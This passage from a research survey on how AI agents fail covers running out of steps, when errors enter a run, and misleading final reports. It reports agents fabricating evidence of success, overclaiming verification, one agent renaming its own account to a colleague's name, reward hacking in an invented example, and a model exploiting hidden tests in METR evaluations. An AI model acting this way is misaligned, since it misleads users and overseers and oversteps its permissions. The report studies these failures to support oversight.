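The labels for running out of steps match best, because a program can apply them. But Ranaldi and colleagues give each failed run only one class, which hides some of these cases. EuroLLM-9B hit the step limit in 58 of every 100 runs. At most 11 of those 58 can have succeeded, so at least 47 failed at the limit. Only 38 runs, or 43% of the model's failures, are classed as running out of steps, so at least nine runs that failed at the limit must be in other classes.

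The categories "wrong output" and "wrong answer" match loosely. An agent that quit an office task early would normally declare it finished, so some runs that did almost nothing probably count as wrong output. A user would immediately notice many of those. When Ranaldi and colleagues inspected 400 failed runs by hand, they found that 13.7% had stopped after meeting only the first of several requirements.

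The labels for repetition don't match well across studies. METR's applies only when the repeated action had already failed, while MAST's also covers harmless repetition. The office benchmark stops an agent after five identical actions in a row, so its runs that reach the limit involve looser repetition, such as rereading files and making edits that don't help. Between 1% and 8% of each model's runs ended neither at the limit nor with a declaration, and this rule presumably stopped those.

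The two larger comparisons count wrong answers but don't record whether the agent checked them. The best-supported description of the shift is therefore that weaker models more often run out of steps, while stronger ones more often finish with a wrong result. It remains unclear how much of this comes from a lack of checking.

### Size, training and step limits

A stronger model is usually larger and better trained than a weaker one, and size and training both affect how it fails. The three Llama 3.1 models come closest to isolating the effect of size, because they belong to the same family and generation. From the smallest to the largest, the share of questions on which the agent ran out of rounds fell by 40.2 percentage points. Correct answers rose by 17.6 points, wrong answers by 19.5, and cases where the agent gave up by 3.1. Wrong answers therefore made up about half of the net shift,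 more than correct answers did.

Size is a poor guide to performance across model families. For *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) read 900 transcripts by hand, 300 each from Granite 4 Small, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1. The tasks came from a benchmark built by Roig's employer, Kamiwaza AI, and involved creating files, extracting lines of text, analysing tables and querying databases. Maverick, with 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), did only slightly better than Granite, with 32 billion, on some tasks that required dealing with uncertainty. However, the totals exaggerate the difference in size, because Maverick uses only 17 billion of its parameters at a time.

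Roig found four patterns that recurred across the models:

- acting on a guess, for instance about how a database is organised, instead of looking;
- substituting something plausible when what the task names is missing;
- letting irrelevant data lead the reasoning astray;
- breaking down under load, with malformed commands or endless output.

The last pattern would usually be visible. Substitution could easily be silent, since the agent returns a sensible result about the wrong thing. These patterns describe habits, so none matches a single row of the table above.

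Roig attributes DeepSeek V3.1's reliability mainly to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Roig points out that the older DeepSeek V3 has the same architecture but scores lower, which is decent evidence that training improves success rates. The comparison doesn't show how training changed the failures, because none of the 900 transcripts came from V3.

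*When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) compares web-searching agents before and after reinforcement learning. The trained agents failed less often. They also gave a final answer more often, so a smaller share of their remaining errors came from declining to answer, and a larger share were search loops or silent failures such as partial answers and unsupported additions.

The same study varied the limit on how much work the agents could do. Raising it made them much more likely to finish a task but only slightly more likely to get it right. One version finished 96% to 99% of its tasks at every limit but was not consistently the most accurate. A higher limit can therefore cause the same model to fail silently, by finishing with a wrong answer, where it would otherwise have failed visibly by not finishing.

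On the office tasks, raising the limit from 10 steps to 30 helped every model that Ranaldi and colleagues retested. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate rose from 38.4% to 49.2%, and EuroLLM-9B's rose from 5.2% to 10.8%. Raising the limit again to 50 added less than two percentage points for any model. Running out of steps therefore doesn't explain most of the weak models' failures, but the published results don't show whether their extra steps led to wrong answers or to the same wandering.

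The evidence on how much scaffolds affect failures is mixed. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) ran six models in three scaffolds, and each model's distribution of failures changed by less than about three percentage points. Stronger models mostly left out tool calls they should have made, while weaker ones chose the wrong tool or repeated calls. But a more drastic change to the scaffold can have a large effect. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, an ordinary program chose which component to examine next instead of the model. GPT-OSS-120B's score for naming the faulty component in most of three attempts rose from 5.7 to 79.4, slightly above Gemini 3 Flash's score when it directed its own search.

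Which models count as stronger also depends on the comparison. GPT-OSS-120B is the weakest of the three models on ITBench, but *GuardianAgentBench* groups it with the frontier models, and the model leaves out tool calls about as often as GPT-5.2 Pro does. A model's rank on one set of tasks may not predict how it fails on another.

### Frontier models in 2026

The largest comparison of recent models covers only strong ones. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,028 transcripts in which Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed at hard tasks from 45 benchmarks. Each model ran in two scaffolds. Two people labelled 200 of the transcripts using a set of 12 failure modes, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.66. A judge based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, itself one of the three models studied, labelled all the transcripts, and its agreement with the human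 labels had a kappa of 0.51.

Wrong facts, faulty algorithms and code that failed hidden tests were the most common problems for all three models in both scaffolds. An agent can't see hidden tests, so work that fails them can look finished to both the agent and its user. The models still sometimes made syntax errors or forgot to submit a required file. GPT-5.4 also tended to give up on difficult tasks, more so in the simpler scaffold. Weaker models tended to repeat tool calls, and on easy tasks they used many more steps to reach the same answer.

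This agrees with the pattern in the older comparisons, but the choice of hard tasks matters. Frontier models rarely fail easy ones, so the transcripts are little help in understanding how they fail in routine work. Shi and colleagues also rejected as broken about a third of the hardest candidate tasks they reviewed. In four of them, the test waited for events that the software never triggered, so every agent ran out of time whatever it did, and those runs are evidence of a faulty benchmark rather than of agents failing to finish.

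Two smaller comparisons include newer models. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer through its screen. Weaker models sometimes tried to close a window but missed the button, which Claude models and GPT-5.6 rarely did. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) analysed 800 runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, on research tasks. It found overclaiming in 78.1% of the runs and circular validation in 69.0%. These rates are much too high to come only from the weaker models. Runs with either problem still produce a report that looks complete.

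The clearest exception is *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), in which agents answer multiple-choice questions with the help of a chemistry simulator. The top-tier models, Claude Opus and Sonnet, failed mainly by running out of steps, with 62% to 68% of their failures reaching the 24-step limit. When the simulator's output didn't fit their reading of the question or any of the options, they reran it. The mid-tier GPT models instead misread something and quickly chose a wrong option. On this benchmark, the stronger agents' failures were the ones an overseer could see without checking the chemistry.

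## Where an error enters a run and when it shows

A count of how runs end doesn't show when they started to go wrong. An agent that submits a wrong answer at step 30 may have made its mistake at step 29 or at step 2. To intervene in time, an overseer needs to know whether mistakes usually happen early or late, and whether they can be seen in the transcript before the run ends. Researchers have studied both questions by going through failed runs step by step.

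### The renamed account

The agent that renamed its own chat account, which ran on Amazon's Nova Pro model, made its mistake early and never noticed it. Wang and colleagues reconstructed the run from its published transcript. The agent was supposed to download code and start a server after Alex Turner told it where the code was.

1. With its second action in the browser, the agent opened the page for managing user accounts. Seven actions later it had changed its own name and username to "Alex Turner", so the company directory listed two people of that name.
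2. It guessed one web address for the code and another for the company wiki, then searched the web twice. None of this worked.
3. It opened a private message to a different colleague, Mike Chen, and wrote "Hi Alex, could you please provide me with the repository URL".
4. Each time the scaffold prompted it to continue, it replied that it was waiting for Alex Turner. It did so 81 times, until the run ended after 22 minutes.

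The evidence against the agent's belief was on its screen. The directory showed the duplicate name, and the message window showed Mike Chen's name. Someone watching at that moment could have caught the mistake, but someone who looked ten minutes later would have read that the agent was waiting for a colleague, which is ordinary behavior.

Wang and colleagues suggest three controls. A rule against editing the directory would have prevented the renaming, and a check that the message was going to the person it addressed would have stopped the misdirected question. A limit on identical waiting turns would have brought in a person sooner, but only after both mistakes.

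### Three moments in a failed run

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, measured the delay between error and symptom in coding agents. They used Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks in which automatic tests check only the final state of the computer. They ran seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in each of three scaffolds. They dropped incomplete runs and kept only tasks on which they could compare all 21 combinations of model and scaffold. This left 1,794 runs on 89 tasks; 1,184 of the runs failed and 610 succeeded.

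For each failed run, annotators marked up to three steps:

- the **decisive error**, the mistake that determined the eventual failure, which need not be the first mistake in the run;
- **lock-in**, the point after which the agent never got back on a correct path;
- the **first visible sign** of trouble, such as an error message or a failed check, if there was one.

Half of the failed runs had reached the decisive error by step 7 and lock-in by about step 12. Of the failed runs that showed a visible sign, half had done so by about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so a typical one went wrong about a quarter of the way through and showed no sign until past the halfway point, if it showed one.

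The time for recovery was usually shorter than the difference between 7 and 12 suggests. The median interval between the decisive error and lock-in was one step. In 39% of the failed runs there was no interval, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. The delay of nine or ten steps before a visible sign is also a difference between two medians, and it leaves out runs that never showed a sign. Zhao and colleagues report elsewhere that 72% of failed runs received an error signal. If they counted the same kind of sign in both places, more than a quarter of the failed runs never showed one.

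In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2 it ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command printed nothing, which the agent took as success, although it was still outside the repository. By step 6 it had settled on the wrong directory, where it then wrote every page. At step 23 it tried to record its work with git and got the error "not a git repository".

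The command for changing directory also prints nothing when it works, so the agent could not have told from the lack of output where it was. It could have found out with one short command that prints the current directory's name.

In this example, Zhao and colleagues place lock-in at step 6 because the agent did not correct its course after that, though they acknowledge that they don't know whether recovery was impossible. Somebody could presumably have moved the finished pages into the repository even at step 23. The timings therefore describe what agents do when left alone, and a person who steps in after lock-in may still be able to correct the run.

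Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people then independently reviewed each failed run and settled every label. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.83 for causes and at least 0.94 for the three steps. Both started from the same draft, so they would probably have agreed less working from scratch.

The full benchmark would have produced 5,040 runs, but 1,197 crashed, timed out or otherwise did not finish. Zhao and colleagues left these out because they considered most of them infrastructure faults. Timeouts are among the easiest failures to notice, so excluding them probably makes the share of silent failures somewhat higher in this sample than among agents' failures in general.

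Zhao and colleagues tested whether a failure could be spotted as it happened. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening portions of 600 runs, without the outcomes, and asked whether each run had already locked in. When it said yes, it was right 82% of the time. But it caught only 18.2% of the locked-in runs when given the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. It flagged fewer than one in ten failures before lock-in.

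Having the task's requirements helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 catch some errors much more than others. When the problem lay in the computing environment, the requirements raised the share of cases it caught only from 38% to 42%, since the agent's own behaviour revealed the problem. When the agent had ignored a requirement, they raised the share from 3% to 22%. A human overseer may do better or worse than the model but would face the same difficulty, because someone who has forgotten a requirement can watch an agent violate it without noticing anything wrong.

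### Acting on a wrong assumption

Zhao and colleagues also labelled the cause of each decisive error. They call it an epistemic error if the agent ignored, forgot or misread needed information it already had, and a competence error if the agent lacked the knowledge or skill.

| Group | Cause of the decisive error | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (57.9%) | Acted on an unverified assumption | 30.7% |
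| | Ignored or forgot a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| | Misread output or an error message | 4.4% |
| | Carried on despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| | Acted before basic checks | 3.7% |
| Competence (32.8%) | Lacked the necessary knowledge | 24.0% |
| | Chose a reasonable approach but carried it out wrongly | 8.8% |
| Environment (9.4%) | Met an external obstacle | 8.8% |
| | Other | 0.6% |

In their example of a false assumption, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to set up a shared directory at /srv/shared. It first tried sudo, which runs a command with administrator rights, and got the message "sudo: not found". The message means only that the program is not installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked administrator rights.

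The agent's next command had two parts. The first was meant to create the directory without sudo, and the second, which would run only if the first succeeded, used sudo to create a user group. The same message came back. It must have come from the second part, which meant the directory had been created. The agent concluded that it hadn't and built the directory under its home folder instead. That folder was /root, the administrator's home folder, so the agent probably had full rights all along.

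At the end, the agent checked the access rules on its new directory and found them all in order. The check did not test whether the directory was in the right place, but an overseer who saw that the agent had verified its work would have been reassured anyway.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents more often misuse information than lack ability. But the two can be hard to tell apart. Someone who knows Linux well would not take a missing program as a sign of missing rights, so another reader could reasonably count this run as a gap in knowledge. If about one in eight of all the failures were moved from the epistemic group to the competence group, the groups would be the same size.

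Epistemic errors were the largest group in all 21 combinations of model and scaffold, at 44% to 80% of failures. Their share does not seem to rise or fall as agents improve. Success rates ranged from 19% to 45%, and the correlation between success rate and epistemic share is only about 0.27, which could easily be chance with 21 combinations. Zhao and colleagues do not publish the timings for each model, so it is unclear from their results whether errors stay hidden longer in runs by stronger agents.

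### After lock-in

Most agents kept working after lock-in. Zhao and colleagues classified each failed run by the behaviour that took up most of its remaining steps, and counted all the remaining steps as wasted.

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
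| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Repairing the wrong problem and repeating the same approach together account for 68% of the wasted steps. Both produce long transcripts in which the agent is plainly struggling, so an overseer has a chance of noticing them. Useless checks were the most common behaviour, but they are harder to spot because they would look like care to someone skimming the transcript.

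Agents fabricated evidence of success in 26% of the failed runs. The table understates this because in many of those runs another behaviour took up more steps. The failed runs with fabrication make up about 17% of all 1,794 runs. The overall share may well be higher, since successful runs can also contain fabrication, as when the treasurer's agent got the right total but invented the check.

In 84% of cases the fabrication began at lock-in or later, and the median onset was at lock-in. Zhao and colleagues infer that fabrication is a response to failure and not a cause of it. The timing may partly follow from the definition of lock-in. Annotators marked it at the step where the agent stops correcting its course, and an agent that starts inventing evidence of success usually stops looking for its mistake. Either way, the overseer usually gets the false reassurance just when the agent has stopped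 making real progress.

In 71% of successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. The median recovery took 5 steps, compared with 12 for the recovery attempts in failed runs. Zhao and colleagues recommend capping the effort an agent puts into a recovery. A cap would save steps but also cut off some slow recoveries that would have worked, and the two medians don't show how many.

Zhao and colleagues also found that agents responded to an error signal in 92% of successful runs but only 37% of failed ones, although signals were about equally common in both. The 92% must refer to runs that received a signal, because only 74% of successful runs received one. The comparison is also biased against failed runs, because it counts responses only up to lock-in, and the first signal often came later. If an agent locked in at step 12 and the first signal came at step 16, no response could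 be counted. Successful agents never locked in, so they could respond at any point in the run. Some of the difference probably reflects better use of signals by successful agents, and some reflects signals that came too late in failed runs.

### Evidence that no agent used

Wang and colleagues looked for such warnings in their 95 failed multi-agent runs. Seven came from MAD, the transcripts behind the MAST taxonomy. The other 88 came from Who&When, a collection of 184 failures that Zhang, Yin and colleagues published in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). Who&When has 58 runs by Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of agents, and 126 by teams that the program CaptainAgent assembled for each question. Its questions require searching the web, reading files or calculating.

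The human labels in Who&When mark one decisive step per run. Zhang and colleagues define a mistake as decisive if correcting it, and then acting correctly from there on, would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts. Three experts judged this from the logs. They spent 84 hours on the 184 runs, or about 27 minutes per run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these cases by discussion.

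Wang and colleagues looked for the earliest fault that led to each run's failure. A separate instance of Claude read each transcript in full and annotated it. In the Who&When runs, the fault entered a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the final symptom appeared a median of 67% of the run's length later.

These fractions depend on how long an agent carries on after its mistake. The agent in the chat program finished renaming itself after roughly 9 of its 98 actions, or 0.09 of the run. Without the 81 turns of waiting that followed, the same mistake would have fallen about halfway through. This run comes from another benchmark and is not among the 95, but a long, fruitless ending makes the first fault in any run look early. The median of step 7 that Zhao and colleagues report does not have this problem, and it also suggests that errors start early.

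Wang and colleagues did not use the experts' labels during the annotation. Claude chose the same step as the experts in 40 of 88 runs and was at most one step away in 52. It chose an earlier step in 37 runs, often because a plan already contained the wrong assumption that an agent later acted on. It chose a later step in 11, usually because the agents had repaired the mistake that the experts marked.

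Claude's and the experts' choices were within one step of each other in 66% of the short runs by CaptainAgent teams. Those runs had a median length of nine steps, so random choices would be that close about 31% of the time. For the much longer Magentic-One runs, the choices were that close 45% of the time, compared with about 9% by chance. Claude clearly did better than chance, but in more than half of the long runs it placed the fault at least two steps away from the experts' choice. Part of the disagreement comes from the different definitions, but nobody has measured how much.

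In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the transcript contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure occurred. In 32 of these, the evidence was already there when the error was made. Agents acted on the evidence in seven of the 68 runs. In 60 (88%), an agent had the evidence but did not act on it. No agent mentioned it in 41 of those 60 runs, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent, assigned to verify a list of nearby gyms, noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

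Wang and colleagues describe a similar lapse in a team of agents repairing a slider in Matplotlib, a program for drawing charts. One agent ran a test that opened an interactive window, but nobody operated it. The agent reported that the fault was resolved, but ended its report by saying that its output was "just an example". The agent in charge thanked it for the results, declared the repair tested and ended the task. Anybody who read the first agent's report to the end could have caught this, but the final message showed only that the repair had passed a test.

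The 72% may overstate how useful such evidence would be to an overseer. Claude looked for contradictions in transcripts of runs it knew had failed. The study included no successful runs for comparison, and those probably also contain remarks and results that seem to contradict the agent. An overseer who investigated every apparent contradiction might spend a lot of time on runs that were going well.

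Claude judged fabrication to be the original fault in 25 of these 95 runs (26%), the same percentage as in the coding study. The agents here typically began by inventing a fact or lookup, or by passing a tool a placeholder such as a made-up file path, whereas the coding agents mostly invented success after they had already failed. Fabrication was the first fault in 39% of the runs by CaptainAgent teams but only 7% of those by Magentic-One, so its frequency depends heavily on the system.

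Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to the moment before an early fault and letting it try again would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so restoring the agent would not have removed it. In the remaining four, the error had already spread to information that several agents shared. These judgements are based on the transcripts, and nobody restored and reran the agents. A second attempt might also turn out differently by chance, because a model can produce different outputs from the same input.

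The crashes in which the scaffold printed an answer that no agent had written also complicate the human labels. In 21 of those 25 runs, the experts blamed an agent other than the coordinator, whose call the content filter had blocked. They may have been right, since that agent may have made a real mistake earlier. But under their definition a mistake is decisive only if correcting it would have led to success, and the filter might have stopped the corrected run too. The scaffold and the content filter produced the final symptom in this way in 55% of the Magentic-One runs that Claude annotated.

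### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

If errors tend to enter early, an agent that has got through the first part of a task should be less likely to fail in the next part. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a simpler model in which the risk of failure stays constant, based on METR's measurements of success on tasks of different lengths.

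In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with the task's length measured by how long a human expert would take. The agent's 50% time horizon then works like a half-life. If the horizon is *h* and the task would take an expert time *t*, the agent's chance of success is 0.5^(*t*/*h*).

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes. For a 118-minute task, the exponent is 2 and the chance of success is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, because the agent has a 50% chance of getting through each 59-minute half. The same formula predicts that the agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 19 minutes (0.32 × 59). METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

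Ord suggested that a constant failure rate could arise if a task consists of many parts and failing any one of them fails the whole. This would mean that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes, but not that they never recover. The finding that 71% of successful runs contained a repaired error would fit the model as long as unrepaired errors arrive at a steady rate.

Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data, which adds a parameter, *k*, for whether the risk changes. The chance of success becomes 0.5^((*t*/*h*)^*k*). If *k* is 1, the risk is constant, and if it is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. The estimate of *k* was below 1 for every model and around 0.6 for most.

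The difference matters most for very short and very long tasks. The table applies both formulas to an agent with a horizon of 59 minutes.

| Time an expert needs | Success with constant risk | Success with falling risk (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% |
| 59 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 24% | 35% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% |

On the shortest tasks, falling risk means about 6 failures in 100 instead of 1. These are also the tasks where users are most likely to trust the agent without checking. The figures are very uncertain. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, and its estimate of the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time is about 20 times higher. Ord concludes that nobody knows how long a task agents can do that reliably.

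Newer models have a lower risk at every task length, but *k* has hardly changed. For people, *k* is about 0.37, so their success rate falls more slowly on long tasks, possibly because they are better at correcting their mistakes. But Ord pointed out in 2025 that combining people of different abilities would produce the same pattern even if each person's risk were constant.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can also make an agent's failure rate fall during a run, even if the risk on each kind of task stays constant. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of failing per hour of expert work on hard tasks and a 10% chance on easy ones, and that the two kinds are equally common. It fails in 30% of runs in the first hour. Most of the remaining runs are on easy tasks, so the agent fails in only 24% of remaining runs in the second hour and 19% in the third. METR's data cannot rule this out, because they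 record whether a run succeeded but not when it went wrong.

For the same reason, errors can make further errors more likely even when the average falls. Wang and colleagues collected several results of this sort. When GPT-4 edited code in a scaffold called SWE-agent, its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Harder tasks could explain part of that drop. In another experiment, in which agents repeated the same tasks, an unusual tool call raised the chance that the next would be unusual by 22.7 percentage points, even after the researchers controlled for the model and the task.

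Wang and colleagues use invented numbers to illustrate how much recovery matters in such a process. At each step, an agent on the right path has a 3% chance of making an error, and each uncorrected error has a 5% chance of becoming fatal. If the agent never corrects errors, about one run in ten gets through 100 steps without a fatal error. If it has a 25% chance per step of correcting an error, about six in ten do.

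## What agents say when they finish

Someone who follows a run step by step may catch an early mistake, but many people who give work to an agent read only its final message. The model that made the mistake may also have written that message. In the Terminal-Bench runs, agents fabricated evidence of success in about a quarter of the failures. Other final messages mislead the reader without containing a false statement.

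### Four kinds of misleading finish

The treasurer's failed runs included an unverified answer and a fabricated report. The table compares them with an overstated answer and a case of reward hacking. In the last example, she asks for a script she can run every year and supplies a test that compares the script's output with this year's correct total.

| Kind | What the transcript shows | What the final message says |
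|---|---|---|
| Unverified answer | The script skips amounts it cannot read and prints 1380. The agent runs nothing else. | "The total is £1,380." |
| Overstated answer | The agent runs the same script again and gets 1380 again. | "The total is £1,380. I have thoroughly verified it." |
| Fabricated report | The agent never counts the rows. | "The total is £1,380. I counted the rows, and all 48 are in the sum." |
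| Reward hacking | The agent opens the test, finds the figure 1440, and writes a script that prints 1440 without reading the payments. | "The script passes your test." |

Reward hacking means exploiting the way work is scored instead of doing the work. In this example, everything in the final message is true and this year's total is right, but next year the script will still print 1440 whatever the members pay. The message is misleading because it leaves this out. If the agent also said that the script sums the payments, the report would be fabricated.

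Of the four kinds, only the fabricated report has to contain a false statement about what the agent did. The unverified answer gives a wrong total but makes no claim about how the agent reached it, and it would still be unverified if the total were right. Overstatement is a matter of degree. Here the only check was a rerun, which does not show whether the result is right, so "thoroughly verified" greatly overstates how much the agent checked.

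None of these outcomes shows that the agent meant to mislead anyone. An agent might plan to count the rows, lose track of whether it did, and report the count as done because it was in the plan. The reader would see the same false statement if the agent had set out to deceive.

The reasoning that some models write before they answer, called the chain of thought, gives better but mixed evidence. Forkast, a news site, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often played down or omitted cheating in its summaries for users while calling the same strategy cheating in its chain of thought. In those cases, the model had identified the problem before it wrote the summary. By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that in tests with broken tools or impossible coding tasks, the model's reasoning often described the fault as temporary or included a plan to disclose it. The final response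 could still present unverified work as complete.

### Data analysis without the analysis

Researchers were already describing invented work in 2025. *IDA-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 25 data analysis tasks taken from notebooks published on Kaggle, a site for sharing data and code. Another language model played the user and gave instructions one step at a time. The agent wrote and ran Python code, then saved its predictions in a file. A run succeeded if its predictions scored at least as well as the original notebook's. The best three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each succeeded 40% of the time.

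Many of the agents reported work they had not done. Claude 3.7 Sonnet claimed to have optimised the settings of a predictive model when it had only chosen some. o3 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote summaries without running any code and made up numerical results. Li and colleagues give examples but do not count how often this happened. Their other figures are consistent with it, though, since o3 produced an average of about one piece of code per run, while the other models produced between 7 and 12.

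These false claims differ in how easily a user could have caught them. Only three of o3's 25 runs left a valid file of predictions, so a user who tried to open the file would usually have discovered the problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet left a valid file every time, so opening it would not have revealed that the claim about the settings was false. The user would have had to read the code or ask what alternatives the agent had tried.

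*IDA-Bench* also describes a problem that may explain some false reports as honest mistakes. Li and colleagues found that when a block of code failed halfway through, DeepSeek-V3 sometimes continued as if the whole block had run, and its later code referred to things that did not exist. If the later code doesn't need those things, no error appears, and the agent may mistakenly report that it completed the missing steps.

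### Replies that the reader cannot use

An accurate report is not much use if its reader can't understand it. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* by having eight recent models work on four research and business projects. Each project consisted of 15 scripted requests over three sessions, which gave 480 replies in total.

A reply failed if any of three things was true:

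- the requester could not interpret it from their own messages and files and the agent's earlier replies;
- it was in the wrong language;
- it did not answer the request.

In one failed reply, Claude Opus 5 compared its findings with "R07" and "R09". Its search tool had used these labels for two papers, but the requester had never seen the labels.

A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the replies. It listed the questions that someone in the requester's position would need answered to understand the reply. It then looked for a passage that answered each question, first in the reply and then in what the requester had already seen. The reply failed if any question had no answer in either place.

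To test this judge, Jiang and colleagues had five people label 300 replies. The judge agreed with the majority about as well as the individual annotators did, with a kappa of 0.60. It was somewhat too strict on this set, failing 34 of the 109 replies that most annotators accepted and passing 20 of the 191 that most rejected. On a later set of 83 replies, the judge failed 51% and the annotators failed an average of 52%.

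Of the 480 replies, 258 (54%) failed. The table also shows how the failure rate varied with the amount of work before the reply. A tool-calling turn is a message in which the agent calls one or more tools.

| Model | All replies | No tool-calling turns | 1–2 turns | 3 or more turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 82% | 67% | 56% | 89% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 65% | 71% | 50% | 71% |
| MiniMax M3 | 53% | 43% | 58% | 62% |
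| GLM-5.3 | 52% | 43% | 42% | 68% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 56% | 28% | 76% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 50% | 63% | 37% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48% | 39% | 44% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% | 20% | 24% | 54% |
| All models | 54% | 48% | 40% | 70% |

Replies failed most often after three or more turns of tool use and least often after one or two, with replies that used no tools in between. Part of the difference comes from the mix of models. Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used the most turns and had the highest failure rates, which raises the rate in the last column. If every model counts equally, the gap between no turns and three or more shrinks from 22 percentage points to about 16. The remaining gap may exist partly because requests that need more work are also harder to answer clearly.

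A likely reason is that agents invent labels for their test runs and settings as they work, write them in their notes, and keep using them in the reply. Such labels appeared in 42% of the failed replies. They are avoidable, since none of GPT-5.6 Sol's 18 failed replies contained one.

A reply can be usable and still be false. The fabricated row count in the treasurer's example would easily pass this test because anyone can understand it. A confusing reply at least alerts the requester that something is missing, but it can also hide an error in a sentence the requester can't understand well enough to check.

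Jiang and colleagues therefore also had a model compare replies with the agent's record of its work. The model counted a statement as a factual error if the record contradicted it or did not contain it, and found an average of 0.73 errors per reply in a sample of 256 replies. It may have overcounted errors in long runs, because it saw only the last 120,000 characters of the record and could have missed earlier evidence that a statement was true.

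Telling the agent that the user had not seen its work made almost no difference to how usable its replies were. Sending it a more specific message just before it replied worked better. The message asked the agent to answer the latest request first, report what it did and found, say where to check the evidence, and define any unfamiliar name. The failure rate fell from 52% to 43%, and factual errors fell from 0.73 to 0.53 per reply on average.

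### How cheating changed a time horizon

Reward hacking can mislead the people who measure agents as well as those who use them. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

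METR's usual rule is to count such attempts as failures. It also published the results of two other treatments.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The figures differ so much because a few long tasks largely determine where METR's fitted curve falls to 50% success. In an invented example, an agent makes ten attempts at each of three task lengths, and cheats once on the 4-hour tasks and four times on the 16-hour tasks.

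| Treatment of the five cheating runs | Success at 1 hour | Success at 4 hours | Success at 16 hours | Fitted 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | About 8 hours |
| Discard | 9 of 10 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 6 | About 17 hours |
| Count as successes | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | About 90 hours |

Counting five runs as successes instead of failures makes the horizon eleven times longer. When they are failures, the success rate drops below 50% between 4 and 16 hours, and there are data on both sides of that point. Otherwise, the agent still succeeds 70% of the time on the longest tasks, so the curve has to be extrapolated far beyond 16 hours to reach 50%, and its slope depends on small differences between the three success rates.

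Discarding the runs removes data where they matter most. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

Counting an exploit as a failure assumes that the agent couldn't have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that it could have. Discarding it assumes that the agent would have done about as well on the tasks where it cheated as on others of the same length. The transcript of a cheating run usually doesn't show which assumption is right, because the agent stopped trying to solve the task once it had a shortcut. Any cheating that METR missed would count as success under all three treatments, so even the lowest estimate could be too high.

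METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. It adds that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the high rate does not depend only on the model. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

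### What developers report about false claims of success

Developers also test their own models for misleading reports and publish some of the results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The published rates mostly fell from one model generation to the next, but each test covers only a narrow kind of misleading report.

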